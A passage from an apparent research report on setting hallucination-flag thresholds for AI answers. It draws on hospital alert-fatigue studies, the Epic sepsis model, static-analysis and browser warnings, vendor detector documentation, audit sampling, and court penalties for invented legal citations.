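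A two-level label marks some statements "low confidence", as a flag would, but also endorses all the others as "high confidence". At the high threshold in the running example, 30 false statements per 1,000 would be labeled "high confidence", compared with 10 at the low threshold. Readers may blame the product more for these errors than for unlabeled ones, and one interviewee said a confident error would probably make them stop using AI. A team that uses such labels therefore has a reason to set the threshold lower than it would for a flag, or to leave out the "high" label.

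Wording fits naturally into an answer, but small changes in phrasing can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different phrases:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

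All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is large for phrases that mean nearly the same thing. The effect also depends on the task. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still agreed with about 73% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure, but". A team that expresses confidence in words should choose a few fixed phrases and test them on its own readers, because a model that picks its own words may use several phrases for the same level of confidence.

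Showing evidence is another alternative to all three. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations on 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, while explanations increased reliance on both. Sources take effort to read, though, and a confidence display could show readers which ones to open. Several people interviewed by Warren and colleagues described using confidence this way, to decide how much research to do themselves.

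A product could also show arguments for and against an answer. Palod and colleagues gave people science and mathematics problems that they mostly couldn't solve, along with AI answers that were right half the time. People who saw arguments on both sides judged 60% of the answers correctly, while people who saw the answer alone judged 54% correctly. With 25 people per group and eight problems each, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

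### Whether to show the number

The best argument for showing the number is that errors matter more to some readers than to others. A flag applies one threshold to everyone, while a percentage lets a lawyer check anything below 99% and a casual reader ignore anything above 75%. The table estimates the total harm per 1,000 statements in the running example, counting one false alarm as one unit. The estimates assume that scores follow bell curves, that the number is calibrated, and that readers know nothing about the subject but choose the right cutoff.

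| Net cost of a miss | Check anything below | Flags at the low threshold | Calibrated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 125 | about 90 |
| 20 | about 95% | 295 | about 286 |
| 100 | about 99% | 1,095 | about 540 |

Showing the number is hardly better than showing a flag for the middle reader, because the low threshold already suits a cost ratio of 20. For the reader with the highest stakes, the number halves the cost. This is a substantial advantage if a product's users include both professionals and casual readers.

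The main argument against showing the number is that readers are unlikely to choose the right cutoff. If the middle reader thought 85% was good enough and checked only statements below that, the total cost would be about 367, compared with 295 for following the flags. The interviews suggest that this mistake would be common, since some people took a high figure to mean that no check was needed.

A displayed percentage also has to be accurate at every level that readers might use as a cutoff, whereas a flag needs the score to be accurate only around the threshold. Readers making high-stakes decisions depend on the difference between 95% and 99%, and a team would need well over a thousand labelled statements near the top of the scale to measure that difference reliably.

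A compromise is to show flags by default and the confidence number on request. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a similar display, in which readers saw coloured words and could hover over any word to see its exact figure. The display increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but its figures were raw token probabilities for single words. Calibrated scores for whole statements might work better.

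## Field records: alert fatigue in hospitals and software

Laboratory experiments on warnings last minutes or hours, while some hospitals have shown doctors computer warnings for decades. When a doctor enters a prescription, the ordering software may interrupt with an alert if, for example, two drugs interact or the patient has a recorded allergy. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. The override rate is the share of alerts after which the order goes ahead unchanged, and people often cite it as a measure of alert fatigue.

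### Override rates and their denominators

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92% of the 7,098 drug-interaction alerts generated by 92,272 orders in 2020. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports an override rate of 95% for 4.4 million alerts of all kinds at two other Saudi hospitals. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that prescribers at a university hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a much lower rate, 60% of 24,849 alerts, in US primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts.

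Papers often state that doctors override 49% to 96% of alerts. This range comes from a 2006 review, reprinted as a chapter in van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The review covers studies published up to 2004, and only nine of its 17 papers gave any figures. The 49% is the lowest rate for one type of allergy alert at a Boston hospital, where the rate reached 73% within five years. The 96% is for interaction alerts of medium severity in Boston primary care. The review's table also has several rates below 49%, including 27% for serious overdose alerts at a British hospital and 35% for interaction alerts in Montreal. The range is therefore a rough summary of a few early systems and is of little use for predicting the override rate of a new one.

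### Why an override isn't proof of fatigue

Overriding an alert may be the right response. In the running example, a reader who recognised every false alarm and acted on every correct flag would still dismiss 70% of flags at the low threshold and 32% at the high one. A high override rate can so come from a poor detector, an inattentive user or both.

Some overrides even follow the alert's advice. In Medina, the doctors' stated reason was "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 27%. If they did what they said, about 60% of the overrides were partly successes. (Doctors in a hurry may also pick whichever reason is quickest to select.)

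Reviews of individual cases are more informative. In one study that van der Sijs describes, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. Adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overrides in three studies, and few or none were preventable in the two studies that measured this. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged only 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, and the others exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure. If the same share of all overrides were inappropriate, doctors would have wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts. But the sample came only from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates.

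Many alerts also give doctors information they already have. In Alabama, only 9.7% of allergy alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts for this reason. The lower figure is safer because it includes only patients who received the drug after the hospital had recorded the allergy. In the other cases, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction.

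However, the Alabama records contain signs that prescribers overrode alerts automatically. They overrode 98.8% of alerts even when there was no record that the patient had taken the drug before, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. A prescriber who read the alerts would probably treat those cases differently. In an older survey that van der Sijs cites, 22% of British general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

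Override rates also leave out alarms that people have switched off. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a US warship off Bahrain in 1987 where someone had turned off an audible alarm because its beeps were annoying. The radar operator was looking away when the system showed an incoming Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews several studies in which staff disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses.

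### Low precision, volume and repetition

The remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. If the cause is low precision, a higher threshold should help. If it is the number of alerts, removing even correct ones could help. If it is repetition, a product could keep its threshold and stop showing the same alert twice.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested several of these ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

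Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further.

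These results compare different clinicians, so they don't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians with more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. Ancker and colleagues couldn't measure precision across more than a million alerts, so they used repetition as a stand-in for low information. A repeated alert can be correct but useless. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats, which could be because of fatigue or because they were making the same decision about the same patient.

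Still, the 30% figure gives a rough idea of how the number of hallucination flags could affect compliance. In an answer with seven claims, the low threshold in the running example produces about 0.7 more flags than the high one. If compliance fell at the same rate, it would be 23% lower at the low threshold, but readers would still catch about 50% more errors there. In an answer with 20 claims, the difference is 2.1 flags and compliance would be 53% lower, which is just enough to cancel the low threshold's advantage. Long answers may therefore need a higher threshold than short ones.

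Other evidence on alert volume is mixed. The 2006 review found no relation between the number of alerts and the override rate. But Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

The evidence on precision is more direct but sparse. Doctors at a New York hospital overrode 68% of all alerts about doses for kidney patients, including 48% of the correct ones. They could evidently recognize some of the false alarms, since they overrode correct alerts less often.

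Clinicians might also respond less to a repeated alert over months, even if each instance concerns a new patient. Ancker and colleagues looked for this in six newly introduced reminders and found a clear early peak and decline in responses to only one, for flu vaccination in older patients, probably because the flu season ended. Six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been paying little attention before the new ones were introduced. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

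People may also dismiss an alert because it comes at the wrong time, and changing the threshold wouldn't fix that. A hospital worker in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and dismissing an alert about something else.

### What happened when hospitals cut or graded alerts

At a children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. This saved the pharmacists time, but we can't tell from the override rate alone whether they read the remaining alerts more carefully. If pharmacists accept seven of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will accept seven of the remaining 50, and the override rate will fall to 86% without any change in their behaviour.

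Removing alerts can also remove some useful ones. Van der Sijs studied warnings about drug pairs that prolong the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle, and can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. In 2007 the Dutch national drug database restricted these warnings to drugs with a well-established risk. Van der Sijs applied the new rules to 49 hospital patients whose doctors had overridden a warning under the old ones. Heart recordings showed that 15 of them had developed a markedly prolonged QT interval.

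| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 49 | 23 |
| At-risk patients with an alert | 15 | 7 |
| Other patients with an alert | 34 | 16 |
| Precision | 31% | 30% |

The new rules kept 47% of the alerts on at-risk patients and 47% of the alerts on the others, so they did about as well as removing alerts at random. They considered only the drugs, not the patient's age, heart disease or kidney function, which also affect the risk. The sample was small and included only patients who had had heart recordings before and after the alert, but the result shows why a team should measure the hit rate after reducing alerts. Raising a threshold improves precision only if the score separates true cases from false ones in the range the team is cutting.

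Doctors' opinions are another possible guide to which alerts to remove. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 frequently overridden drug interaction alerts, and concluded that opportunities to do so were limited.

Grading alerts by severity had mixed results. At the British hospital, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of minor ones. In Boston primary care, doctors overrode low-severity interaction alerts least often (85%, compared with 96% for medium severity and 89% for high). When van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to the alert text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. The extra overrides may have been sensible if the label told doctors which alerts were minor.

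Some of the worst alerts would not be useful at any threshold. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic caused nearly half of all overrides, excluding drug-interaction and allergy alerts. An expert panel examined eight of the 11 and attributed four to regulatory requirements, three to poor design and one to overlapping work between staff. One alert, for example, appeared if a doctor opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. A product team with many kinds of flag should look for a few bad ones before raising the threshold for all of them.

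Cazares proposes adding a second check rather than reducing first-stage alerts. In a made-up example, an inexpensive scanner flags 590 of 10,100 cargo items, including 90 of the 100 that contain explosives. A better scanner then examines only those 590 and flags 108, including 88 real threats. Precision rises from 15% to 81%, but two more threats are missed. A hallucination detector could similarly start with a score that takes less computation, and compare a statement with its source only if that score crosses a low threshold. The gain would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes.

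### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that gives every patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which an alert appears. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version, released in 2022.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested locally tuned versions of the model at four health systems and compared them at whatever threshold gave a hit rate of 60%. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) then reported a silent test of a locally trained version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Two months later came the newest test,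 *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, in which Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the model silently at three hospitals near Boston. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The table counts each hospital stay once.

| Site | Threshold | Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
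| Tufts Medicine | 25 | 3.3% | 62% | 12% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham | 9 | 2.9% | 82% | 19% | 11% |
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 60% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 20% |

The four systems in the bottom rows needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to reach the same hit rate. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get a very different operating point. The threshold of 9 at Mass General Brigham came from a rule similar to Youden's index, which at a base rate of 2.9% treats a missed case as roughly 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

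Precision also depends on what counts as one alert. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, but 24 when they checked every hour whether a recent high score preceded sepsis within the next eight hours. The second figure is closer to what a nurse sees if the alert keeps returning. Wong and colleagues similarly found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

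Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeated alerts, a common remedy. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the model's average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct one, because a patient stable in the morning may be seriously ill by the afternoon. Muting repeats should be safer for AI text, since a false statement about a past event stays false.

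A correct alert can also come too late to be useful. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, an early sign that doctors suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues found an equivalent fall of no more than 0.02, and typical correct alerts in their study came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

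At a 60% hit rate, Wong and colleagues measured a precision of 7% to 14% for the first version and 13% to 26% for the second. In earlier outside tests, the first version's AUROC had ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, but Wong and colleagues' results for the second version largely match Epic's. None of these tests measured whether the alerts saved lives.

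### Static analysis: explicit limits on false alarms

Static analysis tools look for likely bugs in code without running it. Their makers have set some of the clearest limits on false alarms in any field. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes a limit of 10% false alarms for warnings that appear while engineers review one another's code. Checks that stop a program from being built must have practically no false alarms. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) report aiming for under 20% false alarms in the established checks of their commercial tool, Coverity. They found that people began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its warnings were false.

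These percentages are shares of warnings, so they limit precision, not the false alarm rate. Google also counts any warning, even a correct one, as an "effective false positive" if the engineer takes no positive action after seeing it. By that standard, between about 37% and 92% of the Medina hospital's alerts would count as false, depending on how often doctors did the monitoring and dose changes they gave as reasons.

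A 10% limit would be extremely strict for hallucination flags. If scores in the running example follow bell curves, a precision of 90% means catching only about eight of the 50 errors, with about one false alarm. By the expected-cost rule, that threshold is best only if a miss is about a quarter as bad as a false alarm. Google's limit makes more sense for code because engineers who lose patience may ignore every check, and because tests and human reviewers can catch bugs that the tool misses, while few readers of AI answers have a second safeguard.

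Facebook's experience suggests that timing can matter as much as precision. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that engineers fixed almost none of the bugs when they received them as a list to work through later. When the same analysis commented on new code during review, they fixed about 70%. The false alarm rate was the same in both cases, but during review the engineers still had the code in mind. A flag that appears while someone is reading an answer has a similar advantage over a report that arrives afterwards.

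### Browser warnings: a public that can click through

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to ordinary users of Chrome and Firefox, and measured how often they continued to the site anyway. Users continued past 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. For warnings about a site's security certificate, which harmless configuration mistakes often trigger, the rate was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

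People heeded most warnings about malware and phishing, which are rarer and name a specific danger. The gap between the browsers probably has several causes, including that Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome at the time repeated the warning. Chrome users also clicked through the most common certificate error faster and more often than other certificate errors, which is consistent with habituation.

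In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance and colleagues, 2018), over three weeks, participants saw warnings about the permissions that phone apps requested. They heeded fewer warnings as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. This is better evidence of habituation than the six reminders in New York, though it concerns a different kind of warning. Hallucination flags normally look the same every time, so a test that lasts one afternoon may overestimate how many flags readers will check a month later.

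### How flags on AI text differ

Doctors and engineers can often tell from their own knowledge that an alert is wrong, which is why so many of their overrides turn out to be harmless. This makes their overrides a poor guide to what happens when a lay reader dismisses a flag on an unfamiliar subject. The browser records are a better guide in this respect, but a browser user makes one decision about a whole site, while a reader of an AI answer may face several flagged claims.

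Most of the alerts in these records also interrupt. A doctor has to respond before the order can go ahead, while a reader can ignore a highlighted sentence. Highlights may therefore cause less irritation, but they are also easier to miss. They also produce no overrides to count, so a product team would have to record whether readers opened a source or asked a follow-up question, and compare flagged statements with similar unflagged ones.

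Dismissing a drug alert takes seconds, while checking a claim in a chatbot answer may take minutes. But a missed case of sepsis can kill, whereas many false statements in chatbot answers do little harm. A limit of 10% or a ratio of 30 from one of these fields is therefore not necessarily right for another.

Most hospital studies compare different clinicians, or the same system before and after a change, so they can't isolate the effect of a threshold. A company with many users could randomly assign them to the low or high threshold for several months and measure whether compliance at the low threshold falls by half or more. A drop that large would cancel the low threshold's advantage.

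## Product documentation: thresholds in deployed hallucination detectors

The companies that sell hallucination detectors are well placed to run that experiment, but none describes one in the product documentation covered here. Documentation can show which settings a company offers and what it intends them to do, but not whether readers accept fewer wrong answers as a result. In Tech Brew's *Amazon’s new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024), for example, Matt Wood of Amazon Web Services (AWS) presents the company's new check as protection against "confidently wrong answers".

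### Five detectors and their settings

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building applications on language models, gives each answer two scores. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, one measures how well a source document supports the answer, and the other measures how relevant the answer is to the user's question. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a similar tool that returns a support score and adds citations to the claims the source supports. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a detector that returns yes or no. In OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, a language model checks claims against a business's documents.

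These four tools are for businesses that build AI products, and as of December 2026 their makers still document all of them. The current product page for Microsoft's detector is *Foundry Safety*. Google's chatbot, Gemini, also had a double-check button for readers, which Google (2024) said highlighted statements that a web search corroborated or contradicted. Google's current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covers only links to sources, so Google may have withdrawn the button.

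| Detector | What the result measures | Default threshold | Who sets the threshold | What happens to doubtful text | Error rates in the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Support in the source, and relevance to the question (high is good) | None, but AWS suggests 0.7 for some uses | Deploying business | Bedrock blocks the answer or only records the result | None |
| Google Cloud | Rough share of claims that the source supports (high is good) | 0.6, for citations only | Deploying business | Unsupported claims get no citation | None |
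| Microsoft | Yes or no, plus the share of text without support | None disclosed | Microsoft | The detector locates, blocks or corrects it | None |
| OpenAI | Confidence that the text contains a hallucination (high is bad) | None, but OpenAI suggests 0.7 | Deploying business | The business's software receives a flag | AUROC and precision on 300 statements |
| Gemini double-check (no longer documented) | Whether Google Search finds similar or different content | None disclosed | Google | The reader sees an orange highlight | None |

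Readers can't move the threshold in any of these products, although Gemini users could choose whether to run the check. Microsoft also lists no threshold among the settings that a business can send to its detector. The business can choose a medical or generic domain and a summary or question-answering task, and these choices change the detector's sensitivity by an unstated amount. A team that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm can't enter that ratio. It could set its own cutoff on the percentage of the text that lacks support, which Microsoft's *Quickstart* defines, but that percentage isn't the chance of an error.

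To flag single sentences, a product also needs the location of each problem. Google Cloud returns the position of each claim, and Microsoft has a mode that returns the start and end of unsupported text. Bedrock scores the answer as a whole. OpenAI's check can list the false statements, but OpenAI recommends leaving that option off in production to save time and money. With it off, a product can only warn that something in the text is wrong. Programmers in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues found such warnings unhelpful for locating errors.

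The flag also has to arrive in time. Google Cloud designed its check to take less than half a second. With the default model, OpenAI's check typically takes about seven seconds, but one check in twenty takes more than 43 seconds. By then, a reader may have finished the answer and acted on it.

### Why equal thresholds are not equally strict

AWS and OpenAI both suggest starting at 0.7, but their scales run in opposite directions. AWS's Bedrock blocks answers that score below the threshold, while OpenAI's check flags text that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold therefore makes Bedrock block more and OpenAI's check flag less. If both scores were calibrated probabilities, Bedrock would block any answer with more than a 30% chance of being a hallucination, while OpenAI's check would flag only text with at least a 70% chance. By the expected-cost rule, the Bedrock setting would suit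 a product where a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and the OpenAI setting would suit one where a miss is less than half as bad. Neither company describes its score as calibrated, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

Google Cloud's score measures how much of an answer has support. In one of its examples, a two-sentence answer names the right director of *Titanic* but wrongly lists Brad Pitt among the stars, and scores 0.54. An answer with 19 supported sentences and one false one would score about 0.95. A business that hid everything below 0.7 would hide the short answer and show the long one, though each contains one false sentence. The default threshold of 0.6 is separate from this score and sets how strong the evidence for a claim must be before the claim gets a citation.

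The makers also count different things as hallucinations. If a user asks for the capital of Japan, Bedrock can block "The capital of UK is London" as irrelevant, even though the statement is true and the source supports it. Bedrock's Classic tier lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, while its newer Standard tier can handle conversational answers, so the same answer can get different scores in the two tiers. OpenAI's check ignores opinions. In Gemini, Google used orange both for statements that differed from search results and for statements with no relevant results, so a true but obscure fact could look the same as a false one.

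In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai treats two benchmark scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, labels, metric, threshold policy and test software. A business can compare detectors itself by running each one on the same labelled statements and setting each threshold to give the same false alarm rate.

### What the published error rates leave out

OpenAI tested its check on 300 statements, using the financial filings of three companies as the source. Half of the statements were false or unsupported. With the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, precision was 81% at a hit rate of 80%. At a base rate of 5%, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 18%, compared with 30% at the low threshold in the running example.

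OpenAI's results table doesn't include the thresholds behind these figures, so a business that starts at 0.7 can't look up its operating point. The business may also have only a few operating points to choose from. For gpt-4.1, precision is 78.5% whether the required hit rate is 80%, 90% or 95%, probably because the model uses only a few different scores. If so, moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 might change nothing.

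There is less information about the other detectors, although Shelf, a software vendor, reports that Microsoft's detector caught only 35% of the wrong answers in its own test.

### How updates move the operating point

A threshold can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose that an update moves every score in the running example down or up by half a standard deviation, while the low threshold stays where it was. (The scores again follow bell curves.)

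| | Before the update | Scores move down | Scores move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 63% | 91% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 4% | 22% |
| Flags per 1,000 statements | 135 | 67 | 252 |
| Misses per 1,000 statements | 10 | 18 | 4 or 5 |

The AUROC is the same in all three columns, so a team that tracked only AUROC would not notice the change.

AWS advises businesses to retest their thresholds on their own data when they change tiers. A business can change tiers by accident, because an update request that leaves out the tier resets it to Classic. Microsoft said at launch that its detection model would "continuously improve", so the model may change without any action by the business.

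Adding documents can make a detector less accurate too. When OpenAI enlarged the document collection from 1 to 105 megabytes, the default model's precision at an 80% hit rate fell from 85% to 72%. At a base rate of 5%, precision would fall from about 23% to 12%.

Sometimes the score is missing. In *gemini‑2.0 suddenly drops confidenceScore when grounding with a data store*, a post on a Google developer forum, Quentin_Lior reported that one Gemini model had stopped returning its confidence score. Someone replied that this was an unexpected regression and that no change had been documented. OpenAI's check has a similar weakness. If the model's output is malformed, the check returns an error message with a score of zero and no flag. A product that ignores the error message will show the text as if it had passed, so products should mark such text as unchecked.

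When the detector changes, a team can run the new version on labelled statements it has kept and choose a new threshold. When the language model that writes the answers changes, the old statements no longer represent what readers see, so the team has to label new ones. OpenAI provides a tool that calculates AUROC and precision from a business's own labelled data.

Live scores give an earlier warning. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, Bedrock returns the score and the threshold with its result, so a business can log both. In a busy product, a team would notice a fall from 135 to 67 flags per 1,000 statements within a day, but the cause would not be obvious. The number of flags also falls, to about 107, if the language model improves and only 1% of statements are false. Moving the threshold to keep the number of flags constant would restore the old operating point if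 the scores had merely shifted. If the language model had improved, the same adjustment would raise the false alarm rate from 10% to about 13%, even though a lower base rate calls for fewer false alarms.

### Random audits of unflagged statements

To find the cause, someone has to check a sample of statements, including some without flags. A team that checks only flagged statements can measure precision but not the hit rate, because every hallucination it finds is one the detector caught. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, so nobody finds the cases the test missed.

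Suppose a product shows 100,000 statements a month and uses the low threshold, which flags 13,500 of them. The team checks random samples of 300 flagged and 1,000 unflagged statements.

1. It finds that 89 of the 300 flagged statements are false, or about 30%. That implies about 4,000 hits among the 13,500.
2. It finds that 12 of the 1,000 unflagged statements are false, or 1.2%. That implies about 1,040 misses among the other 86,500.
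3. The estimated hit rate is 4,000 divided by 5,040, or about 79%.

At two minutes per check, the audit takes about 43 hours. The hit rate could still be anywhere from about 69% to 88%, because 12 errors in 1,000 are consistent with a true error rate between about 0.6% and 2.1%.

If the scores then fell by half a standard deviation, the next audit would find about 20 errors among the unflagged statements instead of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team therefore needs both logged scores, to detect a change quickly, and audits pooled over several months, to check whether more errors are reaching readers.

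The unflagged sample should cover the whole range of scores. Checking only statements just below the threshold would find more errors per hour but would miss the low-scoring errors that the language model makes with high confidence. Reviewers also shouldn't know which statements the detector flagged, since that could influence their judgement.

Blocking answers also hides false alarms, because readers never see the correct answers that the detector blocked and so can't complain about them. AWS offers a setting that records the detector's result without blocking anything. A business could use it to test a threshold silently before putting the threshold into effect, as hospitals did with the sepsis model.

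### Clicks and dismissals as labels

User feedback costs less than an audit, but it can be badly biased. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* asks users to click the thumbs-down button if they see a hallucination. Users can only report errors they notice, and a flag makes an error easier to notice. Suppose users report 20% of flagged errors and 2% of unflagged ones. With the low threshold, 10,000 statements would produce 80 reports of flagged errors and two of unflagged ones, so the hit rate would appear to be 98% when it is really 80%.

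Dismissed flags are as hard to interpret as overridden hospital alerts. Suppose a detector's precision is 30%, and half of readers dismiss every flag without checking, while the other half check carefully and dismiss only false alarms. A team that counted every dismissal as a false alarm would estimate precision at 15%. It might then raise the threshold even though the detector had not become worse. Clicks on a source are ambiguous too, since some readers open sources out of curiosity.

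Staff can find out whether readers check flags before dismissing them by reviewing a random sample of dismissed flags. If readers dismiss flags without checking, about 70% of the dismissed flags will be false alarms, the same share as among all flags at the low threshold. If readers check carefully first, nearly all the dismissed flags will be false alarms.

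## Court records, incident reports and time studies: what errors cost by domain

Under the expected-cost rule, the threshold is the cost of a check divided by the loss from an undetected error. The examples so far have mostly used two minutes for the check and 42 minutes for the loss. Court rulings and clinical studies give real figures for some losses, but there is much less evidence on how long checks take.

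### Invented citations in court filings

The most detailed figures come from courts, because judges have to put a dollar amount on each incident. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the court permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and fined their lead lawyer $15,500, which fits a rate of $500 per case and $1,000 per quotation. According to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), costs and fees came to another $94,704, and a local lawyer who had barely taken part had to pay 15% of that. The fine, costs and fees total about $4,800 per false item, not counting the value of the lost claims.

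The judge called this case a "notorious outlier", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Penalties are typically smaller in the public database of such decisions that the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. It listed 2,184 decisions by October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company. Lawyers were involved in 587 of the US entries, and 158 of those carried a fine or fee award, with a median of $3,000. The database covers only errors that a court noticed, so it can't show how often an invented citation leads to a penalty. If one in ten led to a $3,000 penalty, the expected penalty would be $300 per invented citation.

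Opponents lose time too. In the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Honl* (2026), six of the nine cases cited in a brief didn't contain the quotations or support the legal claims attributed to them. The court struck the brief and ordered the responsible lawyers to pay $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of the other side's work, or roughly $350 an hour. Most of that time went into drafting an answer to the brief, so the total doesn't show how long it took to check the citations.

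The cases cited in Williams were real, so a quick search for their names would have found nothing wrong. Someone had to open and read each one. At $350 an hour, a one-minute search costs about $6 and ten minutes of reading costs about $58. If an undetected error costs $3,000, a legal product could reasonably use two thresholds, 0.2% for a citation that may not exist and 1.9% for one that may misstate a real case.

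The cost of checking a citation also depends on access to case law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that commercial US databases often charge up to $100 per query, while Canada has a free national database. In the US, people without a lawyer, who rely most on AI to draft their filings, are therefore likely to pay the most per check.

The base rate varies widely between models. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested newer models on Thai statutes, with every citation coming from the model's memory. Gemini 4 Carbon invented 3 of 3,995 citations, or less than 0.1%, while a GLM model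 trained for legal work invented 11.1%. Neither test counted citations to real sources that don't support the point, like those in Williams, so the full error rates are higher.

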